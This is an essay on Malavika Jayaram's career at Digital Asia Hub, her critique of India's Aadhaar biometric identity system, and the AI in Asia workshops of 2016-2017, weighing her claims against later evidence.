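# Malavika Jayaram on AI Ethics and Internet Governance from an Asian Perspective

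## Malavika Jayaram's career and the founding of Digital Asia Hub

Malavika Jayaram is an Indian technology lawyer and the first executive director of Digital Asia Hub, an independent non-profit think tank in Hong Kong that studies the internet and society in Asia. Before moving there, she criticized Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. At the Hub she convened the AI in Asia workshops of 2016 and 2017 and, in 2019, FAT/Asia, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in automated decisions. Much of this work took place in talks and meetings, so the institutions that hosted it matter more than they would for someone who mainly wrote books.

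### From London law practice to Indian privacy research

Jayaram studied at the National Law School of India and took an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, at Northwestern University in Chicago. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's centre for research on the internet and society, she taught India's first course on information technology and law in 1997. India passed its main statute on the subject, the Information Technology Act, three years later. Most of her biographies describe the course in nearly the same words, so the claim probably comes from her own CV.

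She then spent eight years in London. She worked in the communications, media and technology group of Allen & Overy, a global law firm, and then as vice president and technology counsel at the bank Citigroup, according to *Malavika Jayaram*, a biography on the website of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. In India she became a partner in the firm Jayaram & Jayaram and was still practising there around 2012.

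By then she had a second line of work as a fellow of the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a research organisation that had opened in Bengaluru in 2008. She became a fellow in 2009 and helped start its privacy programme. CIS has always worked in many fields, and it lists disability access, open-source software, telecoms reform, cyber-security, internet governance and digital privacy among them. Jayaram continued to work on the last two in her later career.

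Internet governance means the rules, technical standards and forums through which governments, companies, engineers and civil society shape the internet. No single authority is in charge. One body coordinates domain names, another writes the protocols that let networks exchange data, and each state passes its own laws on what people may publish. The United Nations brings these groups together each year at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) to debate, but the forum cannot make decisions that bind them.

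Data protection law is narrower. It sets out who may collect, use and share information about people, and what those people can demand, such as a copy of their record or a correction to it. A typical statute makes an organisation state its purpose before it collects data and keep to that purpose afterwards. India had no general data protection law until 2023, so a privacy programme that began in 2009 had no such statute to enforce and had to focus on whether India needed one and what it should contain.

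An early profile, the Estonian Institute of Human Rights' *Malavika Jayaram*, describes her doctoral work on data protection and privacy in India, which focused on electronic government schemes and "the new biometric ID project", meaning Aadhaar. At the time, she was a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, where she spent 2012 and 2013 working on free speech, internet policy and privacy. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, her campaigning on biometric identifiers, data privacy and inequality led her out of legal practice and into civil society and academia. The dates fit that account, though the change was gradual. For several years she was a practising partner, a CIS fellow and a doctoral student more or less at once.

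She moved from Pennsylvania to Harvard as a fellow of the Berkman Center (renamed the Berkman Klein Center in 2016). She worked there on privacy, identity, biometrics and data ethics, and in May 2014 she gave a public lecture on identity and welfare that drew on the Indian case. Biographies disagree on whether the fellowship lasted two years or three. The fellowship placed her at the institution that would soon set up a sister organisation in Asia.

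### Setting up the Hub

The Hub formed over about two months in the autumn of 2015. At the end of September, Digital Asia Hub's *Governance* (2015) described an organisation that the Berkman Center had "conceived" and that academics from the Asia-Pacific region, professionals and entrepreneurs had helped to shape. The announcement of Jayaram's appointment, Digital Asia Hub's *Executive Director* (2015), is dated 12 October 2015, but the biography on that page has since been updated with posts she took up as late as 2018. The Hub launched publicly in Hong Kong on 26 November 2015.

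Jayaram's role at Digital Asia Hub was more that of a founder than a scholar. According to the Hub's press release, she was responsible for setting its direction, running daily operations, hiring a core team, seeking sponsors and promoting the organisation. Chinmayi Arun, a law researcher in Delhi who helped govern the Hub, hoped that Jayaram's ties to South Asia would help it focus on the region and its priorities.

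Lokman Tsui, a communications scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a member of the Hub's steering committee, argued in the Berkman Center's *New Research Hub Launches to Focus on Digital Asia* (2015) that Asia needed its own independent research capacity. Asia already had more people online than any other region and was growing fastest, he said, so it would have a larger part in shaping the internet. His argument establishes that Asia matters to the internet's future, but not that there is a distinctively Asian way of thinking about the internet. Jayaram had to address that stronger claim in her later work.

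The Hub gave itself three tasks: research, knowledge sharing and "capacity building", meaning helping people in the region to meet, learn from one another and take part in policy debates. Its starting topics, still listed on its home page (Digital Asia Hub, *China Internet Research Conference 2023*) in August 2026, include digital rights, cyberlaw and technical standards, open manufacturing, mobile phones, and the use of technology for development. The page lists smart contracts, big data and the internet of things under "trending technologies". Artificial intelligence is not on the list. The Hub took up that subject, for which it is now best known in AI ethics, within about a year of opening, when Jayaram began the AI in Asia series.

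Meetings were part of the Hub's plan from the start. Before its launch, it co-hosted two panels at the IGF in João Pessoa, Brazil, one on equity and the developing world in internet governance and the other on dangerous speech. It also published *The Good Life in Asia's Digital 21st Century* at its launch, a collection of 26 essays by students and collaborators from across Asia and the Pacific islands.

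Digital Asia Hub puts so much into convening partly because of how internet governance works. If norms take shape in forums where anyone who attends can speak, a group that gets people into the room has more say than one that only writes papers. Asia also has no counterpart to the European Union that could pass one data protection law for the whole region, so a policy paper on "Asia" has no obvious addressee. A meeting can bring together a regulator, an engineer and a campaigner from different countries, who may keep talking after the Hub has left. But meetings leave thin records. An event page shows that people met, but outsiders can hardly measure whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

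### Board, money and staff

The Hub was formally independent of Harvard from the beginning, but somewhat less independent in practice. Digital Asia Hub's *Board of Management* (2016) lists three members of the first board, all serving in a personal capacity. Urs Gasser, who ran the Hub's parent organization, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was the chairman. The other members were Michael Best, director of a United Nations University institute in Macao, and Yuen Ying Chan, who had founded the journalism school at Hong Kong University. The board worked with Jayaram and the steering committee to make the major decisions on finance, research and governance, so Gasser chaired the body that controlled the Hub's budget while also running the Harvard center.

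That is a common arrangement for a spin-off, and two of the three members did work in the region, but it matters when the Hub presents itself as a corrective to Western accounts of technology. The Hub has also remained connected to Berkman. It is a node in the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, which Berkman and other academic centres launched in 2012 because they saw too little international coordination of research. It later joined Berkman Klein and Berlin's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in a project on the ethics of digitalisation. The Berkman Klein Center's *Digital Asia Hub* now labels the organisation "spunoff".

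Little information is available about Digital Asia Hub's funding. Its *About Us* (2015) lists the sources as "individual, institutional and corporate donations" without naming donors or giving amounts. The lack of detail matters more because the Hub has studied platform businesses at length. The Hub's *Future(s) of Work and Play* (2022) explains that it also became a partner of Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores companies on their commitments to human rights, and covers firms in East and South-East Asia. Corporate donations do not prove that a donor influenced a score, but outside readers cannot rule it out without a list of donors.

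Digital Asia Hub has had a small staff. Its *Contact Us* (2016) lists two people for enquiries, Julianne Chan and Dev Lewis, a specialist on China and India who later became programme lead. *Our Team* (2016), which the Hub has updated well beyond that date, has the fullest list of people, with Jayaram and eight others, six of them research fellows. Four of the eight have a background in law, and the rest come from fields such as China studies, education, media and computer engineering.

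Most of the eight joined in 2022, usually for a particular project. Digital Asia Hub's *A Year in Review* (2022) lists Nayantara Ranganathan, Vincent Zhong and Gayathry Venkiteswaran as joining for the corporate rankings, Erika Ly for a programme on platforms, and three more people for one on digital infrastructure. Several had a main occupation elsewhere. Venkiteswaran teaches at the University of Nottingham's campus in Malaysia, Ezme Davis works at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and Lujain Ibrahim, who came to help with communications, is a doctoral student at Oxford. At its busiest, the Hub looks more like a network that Jayaram reassembled for each grant or theme than a conventional institute. This makes it cheap to run and able to change subject quickly, but very little may remain when the projects end.

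### The Hub since 2023

In December 2022, Digital Asia Hub's website menu still listed four active projects: the corporate rankings, the infrastructure work, a programme called Future(s) of Work and Play, and the Chinese Internet Research Conference, a long-running meeting of academics who study digital life in China (Digital Asia Hub, 2022). In January 2023, the Hub published an interview on automated decision-making in China and a post on a series of roundtables about platforms. Later that year it organised the research conference's twentieth-anniversary meeting, with Chiang Mai University in Thailand as local host.

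The public record stops after that. In August 2026, the 2023 conference was still the top news item on Digital Asia Hub's website, followed by the review of 2022. This is weak evidence on its own, since small organisations often keep working without updating their websites. But Jayaram's Berkman Klein Center biography, as of December 2025, also suggests a lack of recent projects. It lists the Hub's main projects under her leadership, and the latest, Platform Futures, ran from 2020 to 2023. A major project from 2024 or 2025 would probably have been listed there.

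The Hub has not announced that it is closing, and the same biography still lists Jayaram as its executive director. Most likely, the organisation still exists but has done little in public since 2023. It is therefore safer to treat its work on AI as a product of 2016 to 2023 than as ongoing commentary, and most of it predates the chatbots that have since dominated the subject.

Jayaram's other current posts are advisory. She helps plan the programme of Computers, Privacy and Data Protection, a yearly conference in Brussels, and sits on the international advisory board of ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. ADM+S's *Malavika Jayaram* confirms the board role. IAPP's *Malavika Jayaram*, a profile from the professional association for privacy specialists, also lists her as a faculty associate at Berkman Klein, where she has had a faculty tie since 2017. She has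 taught at Singapore Management University's law school, but the biography describes this in the past tense. Older profiles list further positions, including committee seats on the engineering association IEEE's initiative on ethical AI and an OECD expert group, and a fellowship at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. The December 2025 biography mentions none of these, so they have probably lapsed.

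It also dates her fellowship at CIS from 2009 until "CIS' closure in 2025". That closure is hard to confirm. Indian non-profits need a government certificate to accept money from abroad, and CIS lost its certificate, as Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2025) reported in *India cut off from Wiki money*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper. On 9 April 2025, CIS halted its long-standing programme supporting Wikipedia in India, which had depended on grants from the Wikimedia Foundation in the United States. The government gave no public reason for refusing to renew the certificate. However, Bluerasberry and colleagues reported only that the programme had ended, and the CIS team was then still looking for a way to continue.

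CIS went on publishing for a few weeks. The newest entry in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Site updates*, a brief on social protection for platform workers, dates from June 2025, and nothing had followed it by December. The home page last changed in May 2025, and in July 2026 it still had a request for donations and no notice of closure. The loss of foreign funding and the year of silence that followed are consistent with a closure. Berkman Klein's biography of a long-standing CIS fellow is a well-placed source, but it is the only explicit source for the closure, which is therefore probable but not certain. The archive was still online in July 2026, with more than 1,300 articles under internet governance alone.

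## The case against Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system

India's government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in January 2009 to run Aadhaar, and the authority issued the first number in September 2010. Jayaram made most of her case against the project in 2013 and 2014, when a little under half the population had enrolled and the Supreme Court had not yet ruled on whether the scheme was constitutional. Nearly every adult in India now has a number, so many of her warnings can be checked against what happened.

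### Enrolment and authentication

At an enrolment centre, an operator records a person's name, sex, date of birth, address and a parent's or husband's name, then photographs the face and scans ten fingerprints and both irises. The record goes to a central database, where software compares it with every existing record. Khera (2019), in *Aadhaar*, calls this comparison a "one-on-n match". If nothing matches, the UIDAI issues a random 12-digit number. The claim that each person has only one number depends on this comparison.

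Authentication happens later, each time someone has to prove who they are. The person gives their Aadhaar number and presses a finger to a scanner. The system compares the print with the one stored under that number and returns yes or no. Banks and phone companies can use a second service that also returns details such as the person's name and address. A code sent to a registered mobile phone or, less commonly, an iris scan can replace the fingerprint.

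Enrolment and authentication go wrong in different ways. At enrolment, the software may wrongly match a new applicant to someone already in the database, and the risk grows as the database does. If, hypothetically, one comparison in ten billion gave a false match, a new applicant would have about a 5% chance of being matched to someone else among 530 million records, and about a 12% chance among 1.3 billion. The size of the database does not affect authentication, which depends on whether the finger still resembles its old scan.

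### Worn fingerprints at the ration shop

In *India's Identity Crisis*, an essay for the Berkman Center's yearly report on the internet, Jayaram (2013) wrote that almost 530 million people had enrolled in Aadhaar and that nobody had ever tested biometrics on a population that large. She doubted that the technology could identify people "in a foolproof manner". Manual labour wears down fingerprints, and malnutrition and cataracts affect irises. Poor people are more likely to have these problems, so the errors would fall mostly on those the scheme was meant to help.

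Twenty years of carrying bricks can wear down a labourer's fingerprints until they no longer match the Aadhaar record closely enough. When the labourer goes to a ration shop for the month's subsidised grain, the dealer enters the Aadhaar number and scans a finger, and the system returns the same "no" it would give for an impostor. The labourer can wipe the finger and try again, or ask for a code by phone, which requires a phone and a registered number. Otherwise the labourer must travel to a centre to update the record, probably losing a day's wages, and the household may have no grain in the meantime.

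The UIDAI said in February 2018 that nobody entitled to rations should lose them because they lack Aadhaar verification. But this protection depends on the ration dealer following the instruction, and a customer whose verification has just failed has little power to insist.

Singh (2019), in *Aadhaar and data privacy*, cites 2 million authentication failures from the *State of Aadhaar* report for 2017–18, which drew on a survey in three parts of the country. This figure does not give a failure rate without the number of attempts. Singh also analysed a hundred video testimonies from people who had lost benefits or struggled to get them. The videos are good evidence of how people lose their rations, but a campaign called Rethink Aadhaar had collected them to document exclusion, so they are a poor guide to how many people are affected.

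Khera, an economist in that campaign, attributes more than twenty deaths in the state of Jharkhand to Aadhaar failures that cut people off from rations. It is hard to prove that a missed ration caused a particular death, but Khera also describes exclusions that don't require such proof. Kapil Paikra, bedridden since a road accident in 2009, had never been able to enrol, and the authorities stopped his rations because he had no number to submit. His wife asked whether she should carry his bed to the enrolment centre.

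Jayaram had predicted that Aadhaar would exclude people through "logistical failures", and this is probably the best supported of her warnings, though the share of beneficiaries affected is still unclear. She was too pessimistic about whether the system could run at scale. It now covers 99.9% of Indian adults, according to Jacobin's *Citizenship by Algorithm* (2025). The UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said it handles about 100 million authentications a day in IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). But this volume doesn't show that the system is accurate. If even 1% of those attempts failed, there would be a million failures a day.

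### Hired operators and the body as password

The UIDAI left enrolment to a large network of public and private registrars and operators, and Jayaram expected this to bring data breaches, mistakes and fraud. Khera reports that the government later told Parliament it had blacklisted 49,000 enrolment agencies for malpractice. This figure is unusually strong evidence for one of Jayaram's claims because it comes from the project's own sponsor.

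She returned to the subject in her May 2014 lecture at Harvard. Nexa's announcement of the lecture, *Does Size Matter?* (2014), put enrolment at almost 600 million. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, gave that number for Aadhaar and a separate population register combined. The announcement is probably right, since Aadhaar alone had enrolled almost 530 million people a few months earlier and more than 800 million by 2015.

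Jayaram said that data was already leaking "all over the place" and that the body had become a password. Nobody can change such a password after it is stolen. Padmanabhan and Khosla (2017), in *Aadhaar After Privacy*, added that people could now copy biometrics from photographs. They also found that every leak so far had come from outside the central database, from places such as offices and ration shops that keep their own records. This supports Jayaram's worry about outsourcing more than a general fear that the central database would leak. Mishra said in 2026 that the UIDAI was using AI to check that a finger or face belongs to a live person, and called the contest with fraudsters "a cat and mouse game".

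Copying a fingerprint can also be a form of resistance. The 2014 announcement promised "humorous and poignant" examples of people using the system for their own purposes. Jayaram developed this idea in a talk at Data & Society, an American research institute, after she had moved to the Hub. She argued that states imagine they can fix a citizen's identity with biometrics, although bodies change and the techniques work better for some racial groups than for others. People under surveillance respond with "negotiations and hacks" that upset the balance of power.

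The abstract of that talk gives no examples, but Khera describes 200 students in Mumbai who copied their fingerprints in resin to fake their attendance. Someone caught using a fake print at a ration shop has much more to lose than those students. Singh notes that people also falsify authentications in ways that deprive beneficiaries of food, so tampering does not always favour the weaker side. Jayaram's idea that such tricks disrupt the balance of power has the least evidence of all her claims about Aadhaar.

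### From voluntary to compulsory

The government had presented Aadhaar as voluntary, but by 2013 Jayaram saw an "inexorable slippery slope toward compulsory participation", as one service after another began to ask for the number. In September 2013 the Supreme Court held in an interim order that Aadhaar was not mandatory and that nobody should suffer for not having it. It soon ordered the government to separate the cooking gas subsidy from Aadhaar. Jayaram called that "a considerable setback" for the project.

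All this took place without a statute, because a parliamentary committee had rejected an earlier bill. No law set out why the state was collecting the data or what people could do if somebody misused it. Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016 as a money bill, which India's upper house cannot block. Ranganathan, in *The Economy (and Regulatory Practice) That Biometrics Inspires*, acknowledges that the act brought some safeguards for security and consent, but describes the debate on it as negligible.

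Jayaram was right about the legal vacuum, but the 2016 act that filled it did not restrain the use of Aadhaar as one might have hoped. Khera writes that before 2016 Aadhaar's uses were more or less confined to welfare. After the act, the government made it compulsory for many other services.

In August 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects a right to privacy, which the state could limit only through a law that serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Padmanabhan and Khosla pointed out that the UIDAI had enrolled many people in Aadhaar before any such law existed, and thought the court might have to annul millions of enrolments.

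In September 2018 a majority of India's Supreme Court upheld compulsory Aadhaar for welfare, reasoning that the state could restrict individual privacy to deliver benefits without corruption. The court also allowed the link to income tax but barred banks and phone companies from requiring the number. "Inexorable" was therefore too strong, because the court stopped some compulsory uses. But this mainly helped people with bank accounts and phone contracts, and anyone who depended on subsidised food still had to enrol.

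In daily life, it has remained unclear whether Aadhaar is voluntary or compulsory. Momus' *Evidence of Things Seen* (2023), a personal essay in an art magazine, describes a writer who held out against Aadhaar until banks and district offices had turned them away for weeks. In 2013, the court ordered the government to undo the link between Aadhaar and cooking gas, but the link has returned in a stronger form. From 1 October 2026, households must complete a biometric check to keep buying gas at the subsidised price, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026).

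The government argues that the rule removes duplicate connections and stops businesses from using cheap household gas. Consumers need to pass the check only once, and can do so at home when the cylinder arrives. Almost 90% had done so by mid-September, leaving roughly 30 million who had not. Those who refuse can still buy gas, but they lose a subsidy of about 210 rupees on a standard cylinder and get smaller cylinders, if any are available locally. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, judges that this amounts to compulsion. It comes close for poor households, which are the ones Jayaram was writing about, but not for households that can afford the market price.

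### One number in many databases

Jayaram's warning about surveillance was more about the Aadhaar number than the fingerprints. She thought that a common identifier would create "a massive surveillance state". At the time, India was building several large data systems, including NATGRID, an intelligence project meant to combine up to 21 databases on tax, travel, credit cards and immigration. Without a shared identifier, an analyst has to guess whether a tax record and a phone company record for "S. Kumar" belong to the same person. If both records include an Aadhaar number, a computer can join them in one step.

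The government replies that the UIDAI holds very little information about anyone, so it could not profile people. Khera answers that this doesn't prevent profiling, because officials can reach many other databases that contain the Aadhaar number. Khera seems right about the capability, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether Indian agencies actually join the records on a large scale. It also doesn't settle a fear that Jayaram reported from LGBT Indians, who wondered whether the transgender category on the enrolment form would recognise them or just put them on a list.

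The commercial half of her argument is easier to assess. The 2014 announcement described a "welfare industrial complex" for which the poor were the next emerging market. The UIDAI planned from the start to let companies authenticate their customers through Aadhaar, and Ranganathan cites a 2018 survey that counted at least 150 start-ups in fields such as digital lending and background checks. Some of the people who built the payment systems on top of Aadhaar later founded companies that profited from the data, with backing from investors associated with the same project. Phenomenal World (2025) likewise describes Aadhaar as a welfare tool that the government gradually opened to business.

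Aadhaar has continued to spread, and more than 600 organisations now use it, by Mishra's count. Banks can run its face recognition on their own servers, according to Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026). Punjabi Jagran's *ਹੋਟਲ ਚੈੱਕ-ਇਨ ਤੋਂ ਗਿਗ ਵਰਕਰਾਂ ਤੱਕ* (2026) reported in November that paperless checks would gradually replace photocopies of the card at hotels and hospitals and for gig workers. This change may help privacy a little, since photocopies kept at a hotel are not very secure.

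### The value of being counted

In the 2013 essay, Jayaram granted that a large part of the population lacked identity documents and that this "does need to be addressed". She doubted whether Aadhaar was the best way to do it. At Harvard she spoke of "a desperate need to be identified" and showed advertisements that urged people to enrol and feel proud to be Indian.

Vidushi Marda, a lawyer with the free-speech group Article 19, made the point more sharply at a session that Jayaram chaired at the 2017 Internet Governance Forum. Marda said that Western debates on data protection focus on limiting what others know about a person, whereas many Indians were asking the state to add them to its database. Being a data subject in India was "actually a sign of power", because it showed the government that a person existed and deserved help. Marda was not defending Aadhaar, and warned that the promise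 of efficiency hid slower harms to privacy and free expression.

If Marda is right, critics who treat enrolment mainly as a loss of privacy will miss what many enrolees want from it. The Indian government has used a cruder version of this point in court, where it called privacy a concern of the elite. I think Singh has the better reply, which is that people on welfare do have a privacy interest, but it arises mainly at the scanner, when a machine fails to recognise them and they lose their food and some of their dignity. They can want the state to count them and still object to this treatment. Jayaram replied similarly at the forum that people lose out if they are missing from the data, and can also lose out if they are in it and it reinforces existing inequalities.

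The benefits are harder to pin down than the government's claims suggest. Supporters said that Aadhaar would bring poor people into the banking system by giving them the papers they needed to open an account. World Bank figures quoted by Khera show that the share of people aged 15 and over with an account rose from 53% in 2014 to 79% in 2017. But many of these accounts were idle. The share of people who had an account and had made a deposit or withdrawal in the past year rose from 30% to about 40%. That is a real gain, but less than half the increase in account ownership, and Khera notes that other policies were also helping to raise it.

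Claims about welfare savings are also weak. Biometrics can catch a person who enrols twice, but they cannot stop a dealer from giving customers less grain than they are due. Khera argues that officials exaggerated the extent of duplicate enrolment and then counted any fall in the number of recipients as a saving. By that method, it would count as a saving if the labourer with the worn fingerprint dropped off the rolls. A sound estimate would have to separate fake beneficiaries from real ones who lost their benefits.

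Khera also observes that Britain provides good public services without a national identity card. But most people in Britain have other documents they can show, so the comparison shows only that a country can do without a scheme like Aadhaar, not that India could have done so in 2009.

### Testing on people who cannot refuse

Jayaram ended her 2014 talk by arguing that India was testing "technologies of control" on a huge population with little ability to withhold consent, and that other countries would then import them. She thought this made a local dispute global. India has since exported the technology to countries in Asia and Africa, and the UIDAI is now testing whether Aadhaar can work with identity systems abroad, according to Macdonald (2026), *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians abroad as it broadens domestic use*. Jacobin quotes Prime Minister Narendra Modi offering India to world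 leaders as "an ideal testing lab for solutions". Jayaram was right that the technology would spread, but finding out whether it has done the same harm elsewhere would take a study of each importing country.

This complaint is consistent with the one from 2013, that nobody had tested biometrics at such a scale, because the rollout was the test and the people in it had not agreed to take part. At the 2017 forum, a participant from Pakistan proposed that leading economies run AI pilot projects in developing countries. Jayaram was "all for pilots in anything", according to the live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence in Asia* (2017), and thought that biometric schemes would have been much better if governments had first run pilots to study their side effects. But she wanted laws to come with the pilots. She said companies and governments often choose what she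 called "low rights" countries because no data protection law gets in the way.

India had no general data protection law when Aadhaar began. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act only in August 2023, after Aadhaar had enrolled more than a billion people. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations until May 2027 to meet most of their duties. Even then, the act will protect people who collect state rations less than it protects bank customers, because the state will often be able to use personal data to provide subsidies and benefits without asking for fresh consent. The government can also exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order.

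## The AI in Asia workshops and the argument for Asian perspectives

Jayaram carried her worries about Aadhaar into her work on artificial intelligence. The Hub ran the AI in Asia series with the Berkman Klein Center, holding three meetings in under four months. She gave her fullest account of them at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva in December 2017. The main records of that session are a report Jayaram wrote herself and live captions, which mistranscribe the name of Sony's robot dog, Aibo, as "eye bowl".

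### Hong Kong, Seoul and Tokyo

Digital Asia Hub designed its first workshop, at the University of Hong Kong on 21 November 2016, to frame the questions for the region. The scholars, policymakers, investors, technologists and artists who attended did not share a vocabulary. *Encounters with Other Intelligences* (Watson, 2016) described an ice-breaker in which people wrote on cards the smart devices they had used and characters from childhood or folklore, then paired the cards and imagined each device with the character's personality. One participant's pair was facial recognition and the spirit of Burning Man, a desert festival where people go to be whoever they like.

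In the evening the Hub put on a show of art that used AI or criticised it. Jayaram recalled that a computer science professor kept asking why a conference needed an art show. After a couple of glasses of wine, he told her that he had already known everything else and that the art "totally blew my mind".

The Seoul workshop, on 16 December at Korea University, covered ethics, law, safety, social impact and transparency. The research institute of South Korea's Supreme Court was a partner. Open Net Korea's *AI in Asia* (2016) lists talks on subjects including self-driving cars, the legal responsibility of robots and safer chat in online games. The last meeting, on AI for social good, took place at Waseda University in Tokyo on 6 and 7 March 2017. A Japanese ministry and the telecoms companies NTT and KDDI helped stage it, and the speakers included Masahiro Fujita of Sony and the roboticist Hiroshi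 Ishiguro.

Judging by the agendas, the series drew on a smaller part of Asia than its title suggests. Of the 18 speakers listed for the Seoul sessions, ten worked in South Korea, Japan or Taiwan, and nearly all the others worked in the United States, Europe or Australia. The Tokyo speakers were mostly Japanese or Western. Neither agenda lists a speaker from an institution in South or South-East Asia, though the Hong Kong workshop included a talk on Burmese.

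Google's regional arm, Google APAC, supported the whole series, according to the Tokyo agenda (Digital Asia Hub, 2017). Digital Asia Hub later listed other supporters, without giving amounts, including Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, universities, a museum and an Indian jobs site. By the end of 2017, the Hub also had a grant from a fund on the ethics and governance of AI for workshops and case studies on the forces shaping AI in Asia, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*.

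Google employees spoke in Seoul, in Tokyo and on the Geneva panel, but this did not visibly soften Jayaram's criticism. With Google's Jake Lucchi sitting beside her, she said people feared that only companies with Google's volume of data could compete. She also brought up software that had tagged black people as gorillas, without mentioning that it was Google's. A funder can also affect which subjects reach an agenda, and market power does not appear in any of the Tokyo session titles.

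### Imported stories

In *The Geographic Opportunities and Challenges of AI*, a video that the Berkman Klein Center published in January 2017, Jayaram began by saying that many people in Asia and elsewhere use "big data", "analytics" and "artificial intelligence" as synonyms. Calling different systems "AI" hides practical differences in what people need to see to challenge a decision. A welfare office that stops a pension whenever a form is missing has automated a rule, which anyone can read and challenge. If the office uses a model trained on past cases to rank claimants by their risk of fraud, a claimant may also need to see the data.

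She also complained that people expect AI either to solve every problem or to send robot armies to kill everyone. In Geneva, she attributed part of this to Western films and novels. She said the workshop series began because its organisers were bored with seeing "really old science fiction dystopias" shape the debate, when much of that material made little sense in Asia. But she added that a lot of Western pop culture comes from Japanese anime, which makes it harder to say which stories are imported.

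Jayaram also argued that engineers had a "strangle hold" on the conversation, with policymakers next and the humanities far behind. This is why the workshops included artists and storytellers. But she offered no measure of this imbalance, and a critic in California could make the same complaint about the debate there.

Jayaram thought South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore would cope better with AI than poorer Asian countries, which she said did not "quite understand what's going to hit them". Later evidence supports this ranking. UNDP's *Exploring the potential of AI to usher in a new governance paradigm* (2025) found few well-documented cases of government AI in Asia and the Pacific, and most of those came from high-income countries such as Singapore and South Korea. But the shortage of documented cases elsewhere doesn't show that poorer countries failed to understand what was coming,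 and Jayaram gave no evidence that they did.

### Robot dogs and missing workers

Sony stopped supporting Aibo in 2014, and some owners were so upset that they sought counselling or held temple funerals for their robot dogs. Jayaram showed the forum a photograph of a priest conducting one, and said she would choose it to sum up the series. She took it as a sign that people in the region see machines as companions as well as tools. A keynote speaker in Seoul, whom she did not name, had argued that a machine with a personality did not seem alien to Asians because they had long lived with spirits and with gods who had personalities.

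Ageing is a more mundane explanation. People in Japan and Hong Kong are living longer and having fewer children, and participants kept describing AI as an answer to "missing workforces". In Tokyo, a Japanese participant said that his compatriots were comfortable with robots at home because they did not want immigrants, and would rather trust a machine that spoke Japanese than a foreigner. Others were shocked that he had said it aloud, and Jayaram called it "a real Eureka moment".

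The remark probably deserves more attention than the funerals. If the man was right, Japan's openness to care robots comes less from a belief in spirits than from its immigration policy, which a government can change. But one participant cannot speak for the whole country, and Japan was already admitting some care workers from Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam.

Jayaram also said that people were not having children "largely because of companion robots". This is wrong, because Japan's birth rate fell below replacement level in the 1970s and the robot dog Aibo did not go on sale until 1999. She may have been joking, which the captions would not show.

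People outside Asia also become attached to machines. A panellist in Geneva said that users of Replika, a companion chatbot made in San Francisco, called their conversations with it the most meaningful they had had. Elonnai Hickok of CIS reported that Indian users of a mental health chatbot preferred it to talking to their families. Jayaram had heard much the same about AI therapists in Japan, and found it odd that people felt free from judgement with a system that stores everything they tell it.

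Jayaram was struck most by how little anyone worried about the workshops' examples, which ranged from diagnosing diseased rice plants to insuring farmers against disasters. "We almost had to remind them to be worried," she said. Participants assumed that a lawyer or philosopher somewhere would deal with privacy and security later.

### Missing from the data or misjudged by it

The best idea in Jayaram's Geneva talk is the paradox that people can lose out both by being missing from the data and by being in it. "Which way do you go?" she asked. The paradox matters for AI because AI systems learn from that data.

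Hickok gave an example of the first problem. Health start-ups in Bengaluru could not get Indian medical data, so they built prototypes on American or British data and showed them to hospitals, which then became more willing to share their own. The start-ups had to retrain their systems for Indian patients. According to *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021), two widely used image collections also lean heavily towards the United States and Europe, and image recognition models trained on them do worse on pictures from the global South.

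A hypothetical bank illustrates the other half of the paradox. Its loan officers have approved 60% of applicants from a city and 30% of those from a nearby village, although the villagers would have repaid just as reliably. A model trained to predict the officers' decisions will learn this gap. If the bank had only ten village applications on file, the model's estimate for villagers would be mostly noise, and more records would help. But ten thousand more decisions by the same officers would only bring the estimate closer to their 30% approval rate.

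More data therefore reduces the noise but not the bias. To remove the bias, the bank could train the model on who repaid, but it has no repayment records for the villagers it turned away, and those records would have shown that excluding them was unfair. The bank has a technical problem with partial solutions, such as lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. The villager faces something closer to a real dilemma, with a choice over whether to apply but no control over what the bank does with the application.

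Jac sm Kee, a Malaysian activist with the Association for Progressive Communications, said that refugees or transgender people may be absent from a database, or present in it as deviants, so that "your shadow is bigger than who you are". They may also be recorded wrongly, and Kee pointed to Malaysia's identity card, which records race and gender and is extremely hard to change. Collecting more data would not help people if the database has no category for them.

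K.S. Park, a law professor with the digital rights group Open Net Korea, was more worried about who holds the data. He wanted "data socialism", in which everyone has roughly equal access to data, and suggested that new Asian privacy laws should exempt publicly available information. India's 2023 data protection act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves. But anyone can use such an exemption, and the companies with the most computing power can do the most with it, so it could easily widen the gap Park wanted to close.

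### "Development" and human rights

Park was also uneasy about the optimism Jayaram had described. He said Asian countries had valued the internet more for its economic uses than its social ones, and he saw them doing the same with AI. His example was a talk in Seoul called "Safety of AI or AI for Safety", whose speaker thought people spent too much time asking whether AI was safe and too little using it to make other things safer. Park feared that this pragmatism came from a fixation on growth.

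He thought the fixation was dangerous because Asian welfare states are weak, so people would have less to fall back on than Europeans do if AI put them out of work. In Open Net Korea's *Three Layers of Exclusion* (2018), he argued that welfare and retraining are still the answer to displacement. He supported the point in Geneva with tax revenue, which he put at 25% of national income in South Korea and 35% in the United States. The American figure was actually about 27%, but many European countries do collect far more than South Korea.

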